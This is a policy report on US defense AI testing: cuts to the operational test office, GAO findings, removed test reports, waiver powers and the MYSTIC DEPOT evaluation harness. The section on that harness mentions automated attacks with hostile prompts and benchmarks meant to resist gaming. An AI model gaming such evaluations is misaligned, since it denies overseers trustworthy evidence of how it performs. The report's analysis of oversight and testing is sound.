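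Suppose the Army signs a prototype agreement for software that spots enemy vehicles. The agreement sets the price and the intellectual property terms. The acquisition pathway, the set of procedures the Army chooses for the program, determines when testing happens and which plans the Army has to write. The test office separately keeps an oversight list of programs that it monitors and reports on. If the software is not on that list, the Army's testers still have to test it, but the test office does not have to review their work.

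The agreement still affects testing in practice. Testers need access to the model and its logs, as well as notice of any changes, and under an other transaction they may get only what the agreements officer negotiated. The instruction therefore calls for test planning to begin alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough to influence the contract.

Two gaps in the testing rules affect the AI purchases of 2025. First, a small experiment with a commercial model may not yet belong to an acquisition program, so one could argue that the instruction doesn't apply to it. Second, the AI manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until testing procedures for them "mature". Claude, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and the language models in Thunderforge are all generative AI. The general instruction has no such exclusion, so a fielded system built on one of these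 models would still need operational testing, but its testers would have no binding AI procedures to follow. The exclusion was understandable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that more than a million people in the department have used such models.

### The order to shrink the test office

Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated May 27. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to the troops. The office would keep 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He also ordered its contractor support to end within seven days and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

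Before the order, the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It later regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026.

The argument for the cuts is serious. The services have their own operational testers, so a large second staff in Washington can repeat their work, and troops face danger while they wait another year for a useful tool. Hegseth made the general case in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His reasoning suits software better than ships, because a supplier can correct a bad program in days. But to tell whether operational risk has gone down, the department needs to know how a system performs in realistic use, and operational tests are its main way of finding out before a war.

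The department has not shown how it reached its numbers. In an August 2026 letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the analysis behind the savings estimate and noted that the department had given no justification for the reorganization as of May. Congress had already responded in the December 2025 defense act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

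### GAO's findings on the cuts and the fast track

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

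Ending contractor support disrupted the office's access to the department's raw test data for about two months, an effect that Hegseth's memo did not mention. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs an FFRDC, manages that data. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although it also set up new units for cyber and space. For AI, losing that directorate may matter more than the disruptions to data access and workspace.

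The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's data. It had not fallen below 237 in the previous four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them, so staff shortages do not explain the whole drop.

GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for prototyping and fielding systems quickly. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this pathway, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the services could choose the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

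That is a fear, and GAO did not report that any service had done it. It also would not make sense for a small office to watch all 110 efforts, since some are probably minor. But the law does not specifically list fast-track programs among those the office must oversee, so a shrinking staff can drop them more easily than a major weapon. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of oversight for them. Many AI projects will never be large enough to count as major programs, so their chances of independent review depend heavily on what Congress decides.

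The department's written test policies are also out of date. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for modernizing them, such as bringing in testers early and testing repeatedly as a product develops. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. According to the August letter from Warren and Norcross, it had not carried out any of them.

### The removal of public test reports

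On July 30, 2026, the test office took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, according to the watchdog group POGO. POGO found the files still on the department's website in mid-August and made its own copies available. By the end of August, lawmakers were demanding an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

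The law lets the director classify a report to keep adversaries from learning about a weapon's faults, but the director must then also give Congress a version that needs no protection. The reports that disappeared were already unclassified, and many were decades old. They could have been especially valuable for AI bought outside the FAR, because those agreements are so hard to obtain. The public can learn from an annual report that a system failed its tests even when the contract is secret.

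### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, asked industry for a way to test any supplier's AI. They ran the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, as a commercial solutions opening, the method DIU had used for Thunderforge. Replies were due by March 24.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* describes two things the government wants. The harness is software that connects to an AI model, gives it tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. The benchmarks are the tasks themselves, drawn from government work at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The notice asks for a system that can:

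- run in unclassified settings, on classified clouds and on networks with no outside connection
- imitate broken or overloaded communications in a way that testers can repeat
- attack a model automatically with hostile prompts
- compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together
- keep assessing new models as companies release them

The comparison of people and AI is the most useful item on this list because it can show effects that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. A model might score well alone but make a planning staff perform worse, because officers accept its bad suggestions or spend longer checking its work than they would have spent doing the task.

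The benchmarks must also resist gaming, change as models and requirements change, and use openly available models to set a fair baseline, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The company would also supply training materials, which could help officials write their own tests later.

The notice calls for criteria that the government defines, but published accounts of it do not establish who would own the questions, answer keys or results. DIU would normally negotiate ownership with the company. The government could safely license the test harness, since another company can build a replacement. It has a much stronger reason to own the questions and past results, because without them it could not change contractors and still compare next year's models with this year's.

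**Test secrecy** appears in the notice as "gaming resistance". *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that testers need to protect their questions just as developers need to protect their models. Running the harness on a classified network should help, because a supplier like Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts there. The company that writes the questions will still know them, and so will any of its staff who later leave for an AI developer.

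The government can also keep test data itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026 NIST launched a program that scores models on data their developers cannot access, starting with models that handle both images and text. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it does not replace military tests.

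Independence from suppliers gets less attention. DIU wants a system with "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to Defense News. That requirement applies to the tool itself, and neither the requirement nor DIU's standing solicitation stops a company with a stake in the AI market, such as Scale AI, from building the tool. Officials could reduce this conflict of interest by having government staff write the final test questions, or by barring the winning company from selling products that the tool will evaluate.

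Buying the tool from industry is still reasonable, because the government needs software that works with every major model and companies already make such software for private customers. A shared harness could also keep agencies from paying for the same thing repeatedly. In early 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency was already separately asking industry about AI testing in its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information*. The Federation of American Scientists favors department-led benchmarking over vendor-led tests, and a government-controlled harness would make department-led benchmarking easier.

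No award appears to have been announced by early December 2026. At its average pace of about 172 days, DIU would have signed an agreement by mid-September. It may have signed one without announcing it.

### What 60 clean trials can prove

Prototype trials are often short, so a clean result can seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose a command gives an AI planning tool 60 independent tasks and it makes no serious mistakes. A tool that fails on 5 percent of tasks would still have about a 4.6 percent chance of passing all 60 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The clean result therefore barely rules out a 5 percent failure rate at 95 percent confidence.

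After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a good approximation.

| Independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A 1 percent failure rate may be excellent for a tool that drafts routine emails. If staff use a tool 10,000 times a week to check targets, the same rate would mean 100 serious mistakes a week for someone to catch. Officials also need to know how often people make the same mistakes without the tool, since a model that fails 3 percent of the time could be an improvement if people fail more often.

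This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 60 tasks are six scenarios with ten slight variations each, and the model handles all versions of a scenario the same way, the trial provides only about six independent pieces of evidence. With no failures in six trials, a failure rate of up to 39 percent is still plausible. The tasks must also resemble real use, and the graders must be able to recognize a serious mistake.

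An update weakens the evidence because the 60 trials tested a different model. The new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. The department's instruction requires testers to re-examine accepted data if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. It also encourages statistical methods that combine old and new results. A small correction to the user interface might leave most of the evidence intact, but the old scores are much weaker evidence about a newly trained model.

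Using the model for a new job causes a similar problem even if the software stays the same. Sixty good summaries of supply reports are almost no evidence of how well a model will rank targets, because the inputs, likely mistakes and consequences all differ. A follow-on production award can pay for "expanded use" of a prototype, so officials may be buying the product for jobs on which it was never tested.

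Fast deployment leaves less time for retesting. Under Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, the department aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If an expert needs 30 minutes to grade each of 300 answers, retesting a model for one use takes 150 hours of expert time. A harness that reruns thousands of tasks overnight and sends only the doubtful answers to people could make a 30-day schedule workable. This is the best argument for MYSTIC DEPOT, and it is also a reason for supporters of fast deployment to want the department to spend more on testing.

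### Which federal testing rules apply

Testing duties for a federal AI system depend on whether it belongs to the military, an intelligence agency or a civilian agency, and on what it does.

| Kind of system | Main testing rule | Important exclusions | Exceptions and waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense systems in general | DoD Instruction 5000.98 | Possibly experiments outside any acquisition program | A Pentagon board can waive requirements that are not in statute |
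| Defense systems that use AI | DoD Manual 5000.101 | Generative AI and reinforcement learning | The test office approves exceptions for systems on its oversight list |
| Autonomous weapons | DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Unarmed platforms and cyber tools | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need |
| Intelligence and other national security systems | The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 and the policies it orders | Civilian systems; some details are in a classified annex | Depend on policies that agencies write under the memorandum |
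| Civilian "high-impact" AI | Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-21 | National security systems, lower-impact uses and some limited pilots | An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing |

The civilian memo, from April 2025, applies its strictest requirements to AI that is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact and keep monitoring them. The memo still applies to some Pentagon systems, because routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, do not normally count as national security systems.

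The Pentagon's waiver power comes from the January 2026 strategy. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth listing "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". The team that can waive these requirements is in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. His office also oversees developmental testing, so the officials responsible for that testing can waive it to save time. They cannot waive a statute, such as the law that requires operational testing of major weapons before full production, but the instruction and the AI manual are mostly department policy, which they can waive. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the instruction in June 2026, so the department had kept it while allowing the team to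 waive its requirements.

A waiver can be sensible, for example if an old rule requires months of paperwork for a low-risk translation tool, or a test designed for missiles that makes no sense for a chatbot. If the department published each waiver with the reason for it and the tests that would replace the waived ones, outsiders could distinguish sensible waivers from decisions to field an untested system.

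On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum drops several layers of review before deployment but keeps language on human accountability and civil liberties. It gave officials 90 days to revise the autonomous weapons directive and to issue a policy for national security systems that follows the civilian memo where appropriate. They had 120 days, until early October, to write standard testing methods for high-security AI. The methods go to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, and the summary mentions no duty to publish them.
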